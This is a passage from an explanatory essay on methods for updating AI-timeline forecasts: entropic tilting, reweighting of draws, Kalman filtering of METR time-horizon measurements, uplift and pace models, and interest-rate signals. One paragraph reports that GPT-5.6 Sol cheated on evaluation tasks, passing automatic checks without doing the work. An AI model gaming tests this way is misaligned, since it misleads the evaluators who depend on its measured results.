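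The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier, γ, to the condition on the average. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero then gives log(N wᵢ) = γgᵢ + a constant, and therefore

wᵢ = exp(γgᵢ) / (exp(γg₁) + … + exp(γg_N)).

A positive γ gives more weight to draws with high values of the bridge variable, and a negative γ gives more weight to draws with low ones. To find γ, she minimizes the sum of exp(γ(gᵢ − m)) over all the draws. The slope of this sum is zero exactly when the weighted average equals m, and the curve has a single minimum, so any standard optimization routine will find it. For small changes, Tallman and West approximate γ as the desired change in the average divided by the variance of the g's. They also prove that the solution is unique, since any other distribution that meets the target is further from the original.

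In the ten draws, coding uplift averages 3.35, with a variance of 1.75. Suppose the forecaster wants an average of 2.5, the value a panel of engineers expects. The shortcut gives a γ of about −0.49, and the exact value is −0.66. The table compares the result with the earlier case, in which 2.5 was a measurement.

| | Stored draws | Measurement of 2.5 | Average set to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder before 2030 | 70% | 58% | 44% |
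| From 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 32% | 31% |
| In 2035 or later | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| TED-AI by the end of 2031 | 60% | 41% | 32% |
| Effective sample size | 10 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

The two methods use the same number, 2.5, but give very different forecasts. Bayes' rule treats it as a measurement and weighs it against the model, which puts the average uplift at 2.7, between the study's estimate and the model's. Entropic tilting treats it as a target and moves the average all the way to 2.5. It also gives the most weight to draw 10, which has the lowest uplift, while Bayes' rule gives more weight to draws close to 2.5. A forecaster who enters a noisy measurement as a target average will therefore overreact to it, and may forecast a large chance of very late arrival that the measurement doesn't support.

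She can limit this by also setting a target for the spread. *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* (Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2014) shows the difference with a forecast of US growth at the end of 2008, when the recession was deepening. Professional forecasters expected the economy to shrink at an annual rate of 2.94%, while the statistical model's forecasts were slower to reflect the downturn. Tilting the model's draws to an average of −2.94 piled up probability at the bottom of their range. With a target for the variance added, the most extreme draws no longer got the most weight, and the result looked like an ordinary bell curve with the same average.

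### Quantiles, bounds and impossible targets

Forecasters usually state medians and percentiles for AI milestones, and these are easier to impose than averages because the new weights can be calculated without a numerical search. A median requires half of the weight to fall before a given date. If 70% of the weight currently falls before January 2030 and the new median is that date, the forecaster multiplies the weights of the earlier draws by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and those of the later draws by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Tallman and West prove that entropic tilting gives weights of exactly this form for any set of quantiles, so Jeffrey's rule is the special case of tilting in which the targets are probabilities.

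New information can also be a bound, such as "the average uplift is at most 2.5". If the stored draws already satisfy it, nothing changes. If they don't, the closest acceptable distribution has an average of exactly 2.5, because moving the average further would increase the distance from the original. Tallman and West call this *relaxed entropic tilting*. With several bounds, meeting each one exactly can be a mistake. If two quantities rise together, raising one to its minimum may carry the other above its own, and pulling the second back down would distort the forecast unnecessarily.

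Some targets have no solution. No weights can give the ten draws an average uplift of 7, because the highest value is 6. For the same reason, a forecaster can't give a positive probability to a period that contains no draws. A target just inside the range, such as an average of 5.9, has a solution, but it puts nearly all the weight on draw 1.

Matching an average can also fail because some theoretical distributions have such long tails that no tilted version has the required average. Reweighting a finite set of draws may still produce an answer, but one that depends on the few most extreme draws. AI timelines have a simpler problem, which is that the average arrival date is undefined if the milestone never arrives in some draws. Matching probabilities or quantiles avoids both problems, as long as each interval contains some of the original probability.

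When there are several targets, imposing them together works best. If a forecaster sets the median date first and the average uplift afterward, the second step will usually shift the median. Likelihoods from independent measurements don't have this problem, because they can be multiplied in any order.

The target can also come from a scenario. Central banks often describe alternative scenarios with a single growth figure and no range. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) use entropic tilting to turn such figures into full distributions, starting from the bank's main forecast. They use the effective sample size to measure how well each scenario fits that forecast. An AI scenario that gives one date for a milestone could be treated the same way.

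### The assumption behind every reweighting

All these methods assume that the chance of the final outcome, given the bridge variable, has not changed. Two draws with the same value of the bridge variable always get the same multiplier, so reweighting doesn't change the model's forecast given that value. For example, new information can change the probability that coding uplift is 3, but not the model's forecast for the Automated Coder given an uplift of 3.

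This can go badly wrong, as another invented set of 100 draws shows:

| Coding uplift in early 2027 | Draws | Automated Coder before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Below 3 | 50 | 25 (50%) |

The base forecast is 70%. After seeing new information, the forecaster puts the chance that uplift is 3 or more at 80%. The forecast is 90% in the simulations where uplift is 3 or more and 50% in the rest, so reweighting gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

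But suppose uplift is high because AI has become very good at routine work, such as writing tests and documentation, while the hardest coding tasks are as difficult for it as before. High uplift is then a weaker sign of an approaching Automated Coder than it was in the model. If the 90% should be 70%, the right forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, so the overlay raised the forecast by 12 points when it should have lowered it by four.

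The effective sample size is 74% in both cases because it depends only on the old and new probabilities of the bridge variable, so it can't be used to detect this problem. The forecaster has to ask why the bridge variable moved and whether it moved for the same reason in the draws.

Halstead didn't fully trust the model's link between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, so he changed the draws before he reweighted them. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware design and production, which would make a very long gap between the milestones unlikely. He therefore gave each draw a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal chances. He also worried about unknown bottlenecks, so he gave each draw a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months. In draw 10 of the earlier table, a five-year maximum would bring TED-AI forward from 2050 to 2046. Edits like these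 replace part of the model's output with the forecaster's judgment. She should record them separately from the weights, so that others can accept one without the other.

### How well reweighting has worked in economics

Economists can test these methods because the outcomes they forecast are published every quarter. Krueger and colleagues started with a statistical model of four US series: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. Every quarter from 1988 to 2013, the model produced 5,000 simulations, each covering the current quarter and the next four. For GDP, prices and unemployment, it used only the data available at the time.

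They then tilted the draws toward better estimates of the current quarter, taken from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters and from specialized models that use monthly data. The tilt applied only to the current quarter, so forecasts for later quarters could improve only through the connections between quarters in the draws. The table shows how much the typical error (the root mean square error) fell when they tilted toward an average, using the survey for GDP and a specialized model for the interest rate.

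| | Current quarter | Two quarters later | Four quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 34% | 5% | −1% |
| Treasury bill rate | 82% | 23% | 10% |

The gains in the first column mostly result from the design, because tilting replaces the model's estimate of the current quarter with a more accurate one. The later columns show whether the gains last beyond that quarter. For GDP growth, the benefit had disappeared by the third quarter after the current one. For the interest rate, the improvement after four quarters was smaller but still statistically significant. The journal version, *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts With External Nowcasts* (Krüger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2017), reports the same contrast between persistent and less persistent series.

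Persistence explains the difference. At the end of 2008, the model's correlation between one quarter and the next was 0.20 for GDP growth and 0.76 for unemployment. Bad news about the current quarter hardly changed the average forecast for GDP growth a year later, but it raised the forecast for unemployment a year later almost as much as it raised the estimate for the current quarter. An AI forecast in which capability accumulates should behave more like unemployment, but only if its draws have the right persistence.

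Adding a target for the variance also made the whole forecast distribution slightly more accurate. For unemployment one quarter ahead, its error score fell from 0.217 to 0.145 with the best version that used only averages, and to 0.137 with the best version that also used variances.

Krueger and colleagues also found some evidence that unequal weights may not hurt accuracy. When they tilted all four series at once at the end of 2008, ten of the 5,000 draws received 55% of the weight. Taking extra draws from the extremes made the weights much more even but didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

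Robertson and colleagues found a similar decline in an earlier test. They tilted a model's forecasts of the US federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, to match the futures market for the next six months. The typical error for that rate was 61% smaller in the first quarter, 23% smaller in the fourth and 5% smaller in the eighth. The forecasts for other variables didn't consistently improve. After four quarters, for example, the error for unemployment was 10% smaller, but the error for inflation was 11% larger. One plausible reason is that the model's links between interest rates and the rest of the economy were unreliable, so a more accurate interest rate forecast could not improve the others.

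Experiments by Robertson and colleagues also show that a low effective sample size can mean either that the model is wrong or that the new information is. In September 1994, the futures market's forecast was so far from the model's that half of the draws received less than 10% of the weight. Matching the market improved the forecasts during this period, because interest rates were rising and the model adjusted too slowly. In another experiment, they imposed an equation from asset-pricing theory that links interest rates to consumer spending. A measure closely related to the effective sample size fell to about 4% of the draws, and the forecast errors after eight quarters roughly doubled.

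New information about more distant dates can also help. *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area* (Ganics and Odendahl, 2019) used forecasts one and two years ahead from a European Central Bank survey, and significantly improved both the central forecasts and the ranges around them. Two years is still short compared with the horizons of many AI forecasts. Halstead's reweighting has no track record yet because neither of its milestones has arrived.

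## Updating from capability measurements

Benchmark scores and similar measurements are the most frequent signals about AI capability. When a new system scores much higher than the base forecast, AI may be further along than the forecaster thought (a surprise about the *level* of capability). It may also be improving faster than she thought (a surprise about the *rate*). These surprises shift a distant forecast date by very different amounts.

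### Level and rate

Suppose the best system's time horizon has to double eight more times to reach a milestone, and each doubling takes four months. The milestone is then 32 months away. If a new system is one doubling ahead of schedule, seven doublings remain, which take 28 months. If doublings have instead started to take three months each, the remaining eight take 24 months.

| Doublings left | Four months each | One extra doubling today | Three months each |
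|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 32 months | 28 months | 24 months |
| 16 | 64 months | 60 months | 48 months |

The extra doubling saves four months at any distance, while the faster rate saves a quarter of whatever time is left.

If the 20% for 2030 to 2034 in the 70/20/10 forecast is spread evenly over those five years, bringing every arrival date forward by four months raises the chance of an Automated Coder before 2030 from 70% to about 71%. Shortening the whole remaining path by a quarter raises it to about 74.5%, because arrival dates as late as February 2031 move to before 2030.

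METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures forecasters' minds. One of its main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also saw scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that these scores rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the growth rate, an explanation that would fit the public models' scores alone.

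METR's overall estimate of a twofold speed-up is uncertain, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3. If eight doublings remain at four months each, they would take 32 months. A single jump worth one doubling would reduce that to 28 months, while a doubled rate would reduce it to 16. Across METR's range of speed-ups, the remaining time would be between 11 and 25 months.

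Those figures assume that the faster rate will last, and whether it does depends on its cause. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites economists who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Catching up can't keep speeding a company up once it leads. A forecaster who thinks catching up explains half of the speed-up should extend only the other half into the future.

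### The Kalman filter

Most of the time, a forecaster has one noisy measurement and has to decide how much of the surprise to believe. Engineers solve this problem with the *Kalman filter*, a method for tracking something that moves, such as an aircraft, from imperfect readings. Each new reading involves three steps:

1. **Predict.** Use the current estimates to predict the reading, and work out how uncertain the prediction is.
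2. **Compare.** Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the news.
3. **Correct.** Move the estimate by a fraction of the news, called the *gain*.

For a single quantity, the gain is

gain = variance of the prediction / (variance of the prediction + variance of the measurement error).

An exact reading has a gain of 1, so the estimate moves all the way to that reading. This happened in the inflation example, where the model treated the published figure as exact. A very noisy reading has a gain close to 0.

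Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double 3 times a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and measures the best system at the start and end of a quarter. Each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so the measured growth over the quarter has an error variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Converting quarterly growth into a yearly rate means multiplying it by 4, which multiplies the variance by 16, to 8. The gain is therefore

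0.8² / (0.8² + 8) = 0.64 / 8.64 = 0.074.

If the measured rate is 5 doublings a year, her new estimate is 3 + 0.074 × 2, or about 3.15. Eight doublings would then take 30.5 months, instead of 32 at her original estimate of 3 a year. If she had used the measured rate without adjustment, she would have forecast 19 months.

Waiting helps because the same two measurement errors matter less over a longer period. The gain is 0.56 when the measurements are a year apart, so an observed rate of 5 moves the estimate to 4.1. After two years the gain is 0.84. However, she shouldn't treat four quarterly rates as independent. The measurement that ends one quarter also begins the next, so an error that makes the first quarter's rate too high makes the second's too low, and these errors mostly cancel over the year. If she ignores this, she gets a gain of only 0.24 from a year of data and updates her estimate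 too little.

A fuller version of the filter tracks level and growth rate together. In the example, the forecaster expected growth of 0.75 doublings over the quarter and measured 1.25, half a doubling more than expected. If she knows the level only from the starting measurement, the filter raises her estimate of the current level by 0.27 doublings and of the rate by 0.15 doublings a year. With eight doublings left on the old estimate, the forecast date moves about two and a half months earlier, a little over one month because of the higher level and about one and a half because of the faster rate.

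The result depends heavily on the 0.8. If the forecaster thinks the rate may have changed recently, for instance because AI companies have begun to automate research, she should widen her uncertainty about it in the prediction step. With a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.33 and the new estimate is 3.7. As with a conditional forecast, she should choose the standard deviation before she sees the measurement.

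### Several releases at once

When several results arrive together, a forecaster also needs to know how much each one contributed. Statsmodels uses a method from economists including Bańbura and Modugno, whose paper on it appeared in 2014. Each release gets its own weight, and the effects add up:

change in forecast = weight₁ × news₁ + weight₂ × news₂ + …

One example in the tutorial tracks two US measures of consumer prices, the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. They use similar data, but the CPI comes out earlier. The March 2017 CPI was available by April 14, but the March PCE figure wouldn't appear until May 1. The CPI can therefore improve the forecast of the PCE index, and its weight in the model depends on how closely the two have moved together.

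An AI forecaster might combine a time horizon with an ECI score. To express both in the same unit, she can use Naam's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Suppose the time horizon comes in half a doubling above her prediction and the ECI half a point below it. If both have independent errors of 0.5 doublings and her other assumptions stay the same, the result is:

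| Release | News (doublings) | Months earlier per doubling of news | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | +0.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 months earlier |
| ECI | −0.1 | 3.5 | 0.3 months later |
| Both | | | 1.4 months earlier |

The time horizon alone would have had a weight of about 5. Adding the ECI lowers that weight because both measure much the same thing, and would lower it less if the ECI were noisier. The two measures diverged for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus observes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model's position on METR's chart alarmed people, although its ECI score was not far from the trend.

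A table like this also separates news about AI progress from corrections to the starting estimate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo revised his doubling time, which raised his rate from 2.2 to 3 doublings a year. That is a larger change than a gain of 0.07 would allow after one quarter. Of the reasons the AI Futures Project gave, only the new models' results were news about AI progress. The switch to METR's new series and a fresh analysis of older results corrected his starting estimate.

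### Errors in METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

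Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some important models. In August 2026, its list of models without a published time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A missing result is therefore very weak evidence about a model.

In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, which has more long tasks. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the main estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. The post *METR Time Horizons* concluded from the new version that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

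In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme fits. The correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026), so it lowered the measured growth rate as well as the level. If the newer of two models released a year apart lost 20% and the older lost nothing, the measured growth between them would fall by 0.32 doublings.

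By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is close to one doubling, about twice the error in the Kalman example. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above that.

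Measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol had the added problem of cheating, where a model passes a task's automatic check without doing the work. METR's June figures for the model were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the series with different assumptions about those times. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally cancels when one model is compared with another. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to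 more skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Converting these errors into doublings shows how much each matters for a date:

| Source of uncertainty | Size | Doublings | At four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 correction | up to 20% | up to 0.3 | up to 1.3 months |
| Failed human attempts | 28% to 47% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.4 to 2.2 months |
| Systematic error in human times | factor of 2.3 either way | 1.2 either way | 4.8 months either way |
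| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 from end to end | 15 months |
| Scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | over 4.6 | over 18 months |

Doublings in task length aren't all equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes and o1 about 40, so a trend fitted to that period includes some unusually easy doublings. Later doublings have come faster despite being harder, which makes recent progress look more impressive.

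Naam questions whether any of this carries over to real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes long at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would be an error of about five doublings in the level. It would matter only if the forecaster had set her threshold without allowing for it, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected some gap.

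He also claims that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. That would be an error in the rate, and so more damaging. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, METR's version of the chart needed tasks closer to real-world work.

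*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports METR's latest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an account from *MIT Technology Review*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse where success required judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is evidence against assuming that progress on automatically checked tasks will carry over to all of AI research. It is weaker evidence about the Automated Coder, which only has to replace human coders.

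A forecaster whose draws use version 1.1 should convert a result from a new suite to version 1.1 units before entering it. The conversion can be estimated by comparing models that METR has measured on both suites.

### Entering a bound or a revised figure

A forecaster can easily misuse a result of "at least 16 hours" by treating it as a measurement of 16 hours. Suppose four equally weighted draws put a model's true time horizon at 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one doubling. If she enters the result as a measurement, each draw's likelihood is the height of a bell curve, as in the reweighting examples. If she enters it as a lower bound, the likelihood is the chance that a measurement in that draw would come out above 16 hours.

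| True time horizon in the draw | Likelihood of "16 hours" | Likelihood of "at least 16 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 16 hours | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 32 hours | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 64 hours | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The average of the four draws, taken in doublings, is about 23 hours. Entering the reported result as a measurement lowers this forecast to 17 hours, while entering the same result as a bound raises it to 33.

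A bound can be informative even when the exact value is unknown. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to one hour for the model's time horizon on tasks it has to do without writing out its reasoning. It gives a range because the model came close to exhausting the test suite. The earlier study's median prediction was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the range is above 7 minutes, so this capability is ahead of the prediction.

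The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a similar approach. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, counts every run with cheating as a failure, though the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. That makes it a reasonable lower bound for a forecast of useful coding work. The highest estimate isn't a good measure of such work because it counts solutions nobody could use as successes.

A revised figure should replace the old one. If the forecaster used the original measurement to reweight her draws, she can correct each weight by multiplying it by

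likelihood of the revised figure / likelihood of the original figure.

When a correction changes a measurement, the forecaster should replace the old figure, because adding the new one as a second measurement would count the same test runs twice. For example, if a 20% correction lowers a measurement from 12 hours to 9.6, with an error of one doubling, a draw with a true value of 24 hours loses 31% of its weight and a draw with 6 hours gains 31%, before she rescales the weights. With a Kalman filter, she goes back to the first figure that changed and repeats the steps from there. She should also keep the old version, or *vintage*, of the series so that people can later tell whether an update was reasonable given the figures available at the time.

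### The three-parameter uplift model

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, which introduced coding uplift as the group's preferred way of dating the Automated Coder, includes a model simple enough to run by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speed-up, so the model follows the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

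Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. Other starting values give very different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months left | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
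| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

All three values have some support. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, and Kokotajlo's 2 was a compromise among several sources. Using a threshold of 32, the median in the group's full model, would add only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's result.

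Estimating the doubling time took more judgment. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the later survey came when Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend, so the forecasters treated part of the gain as a one-time rise and estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower. With 3.5 months, his date would be about six months earlier.

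Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, just as a shared error cancels in METR's trend. But the starting level is still wrong, and the survey can't show by how much.

In METR's November report on Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Using an uplift of 12 in the formula leaves four months. But Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 where the April survey reported 4, which is a third of the extra speed (1 instead of 3). Applying the same discount to the new figure gives an uplift of about 4.7, which leaves 12 months. This result is still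 rough, because the polls asked about each person's own work, which includes more than coding, and users of the best internal model may differ from other staff.

A forecaster can use the formula as an overlay by calculating the date with the old and new values and shifting her base forecast by the difference. If uplift turns out to be 3 instead of 2, extra speed is one doubling higher and the date moves five months earlier, whatever the threshold. This method preserves factors in the base forecast that the formula omits. For example, the doubling time in the full model shortens as the Automated Coder approaches, and it can also change with compute or staff.

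### The pace multiplier

The group's other shortcut compares real events with *AI 2027*. If reality takes 16 months to reach a point that the scenario reached in 12, it is moving at 75% of the scenario's speed. Dividing the scenario's full path by that speed gives a new date:

arrival date = start date + months to the milestone in the scenario / pace.

In August 2026 the group judged that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo said that 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and 60% in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with slowing a 21-month path to those rates, where the path runs from the scenario's release in April 2025 to the Automated Coder in January 2027. The scenario's superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone, arrives in March 2027.

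| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | January 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |

The 65% row also roughly matches the group's April 2026 update, in which that pace led to an Automated Coder in 2028.

Several choices in grading the scenario affect the pace. The forecasters dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and they left out the computing power of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data. Their biggest error was about public interest in AI, which doesn't speed up or slow down AI research and so shouldn't affect a forecast of the Automated Coder. Coding uplift also scored especially low, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Uplift was lower than predicted, but the pace calculation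 treats the whole shortfall as slow progress, even though some of it came from overestimating the starting level.

The same confusion affects the forecast. By mid-August 2026, about 16.4 months after publication, progress at 75% of the scenario's speed had covered 12.3 months of the scenario, leaving 8.7 until the Automated Coder. If progress continues at 75%, those 8.7 months will take 11.6, and the Automated Coder will arrive in August 2027. If the delay was a one-time setback and progress now matches the scenario's speed, it will arrive in May 2027. If progress slows to 50%, it will arrive in January 2028.

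A constant pace is a strong assumption because progress in *AI 2027* accelerates as AI takes over research. Applying the multiplier means assuming that the same acceleration happens over a longer period. Actual progress will fall further behind the scenario if weaker AI also helps less with research, but it will catch up if AI automates research sooner than in the scenario. Thezvi considers the twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though the overall pace had been well below 100% in August.

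## Reading AI expectations from market prices

A forecaster has to extrapolate from a benchmark score, which measures what an AI system can do now, whereas a market price already reflects the extrapolations of other people, who lose money if they are wrong. But no ordinary asset pays out when an Automated Coder arrives. To turn a price into a forecast, she has to work out what the asset will pay, what that money would be worth in each possible future, whose beliefs set the price, and how those beliefs relate to the milestone she is forecasting.

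### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy or cause human extinction. Their argument rests on a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

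r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later), δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which money is useless, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time. Chow and colleagues include δ in the impatience term, but separating the two makes the argument easier to follow.

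People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. Both groups lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of catastrophe, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one percentage point to the real rate.

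Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so its effect on today's rates should be smaller. In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated the 30-year real rate for several timelines. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
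|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% that their formula gives with no transformative AI. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to come soon or investors were badly wrong.

A shortcut gives similar results and also works in reverse. If money is nearly worthless once transformative AI arrives, through abundance or extinction, then a bond is valuable only in futures where AI hasn't arrived by the time the bond pays. With a chance P of arrival within T years, the yearly rate rises by −ln(1 − P)/T, so

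P = 1 − exp(−T × rise in the rate).

The 45% row is based on a chance of about 63% by 2052, which the shortcut converts to a rise of 3.3 points in the 30-year rate. Conversely, a one-point rise in that rate would imply a 26% chance within 30 years, if nothing else had changed.

### Where the argument can fail

When real interest rates move, something other than expectations about AI has usually changed. The US 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The shortcut, which assumes nothing else has changed, would have converted that rise into a 45% chance of transformative AI.

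Uncertainty also matters. If growth could turn out very high or very low, people save more as a precaution, and the formula becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ² × (variance of growth).

If γ is 2, an extra point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, but a standard deviation of ten points in growth lowers it by two. News that makes rapid growth more likely could therefore leave the rate unchanged, because it can raise both expected growth and uncertainty. The risk of a disaster that people survive also lowers the rate, because savings would be especially valuable afterward. Someone using interest rates to update a catastrophe forecast should therefore expect extinction risk and the risk of a lesser disaster to push rates in opposite directions.

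Growth must also make extra money less valuable to people. It might not if AI keeps creating new products they badly want, or if they care mainly about being richer than their neighbors.

Historical evidence supports a link between growth and interest rates, but only for ordinary growth. In data from the US, UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues found the same relationship in surveys of growth expectations covering 89 countries, though earlier studies using other measures of real rates found a weak or negative one. None of these countries faced growth of 30% a year, and there is no historical record of how extinction risk affects bonds.

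A commenter on the original essay objected that most bond traders have no estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and that prices can't reflect analysis nobody has done. Others replied that traders who ignored the question would be missing out on large profits. But a trader who is right about 2040 may have to wait many years for other investors to agree, and may lose money in the meantime. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin discussed, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

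### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on too many things for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how rates changed when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in US government bond yields from 30 trading days before the release to 30 days after it. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it pays out, so yields fall when prices rise.

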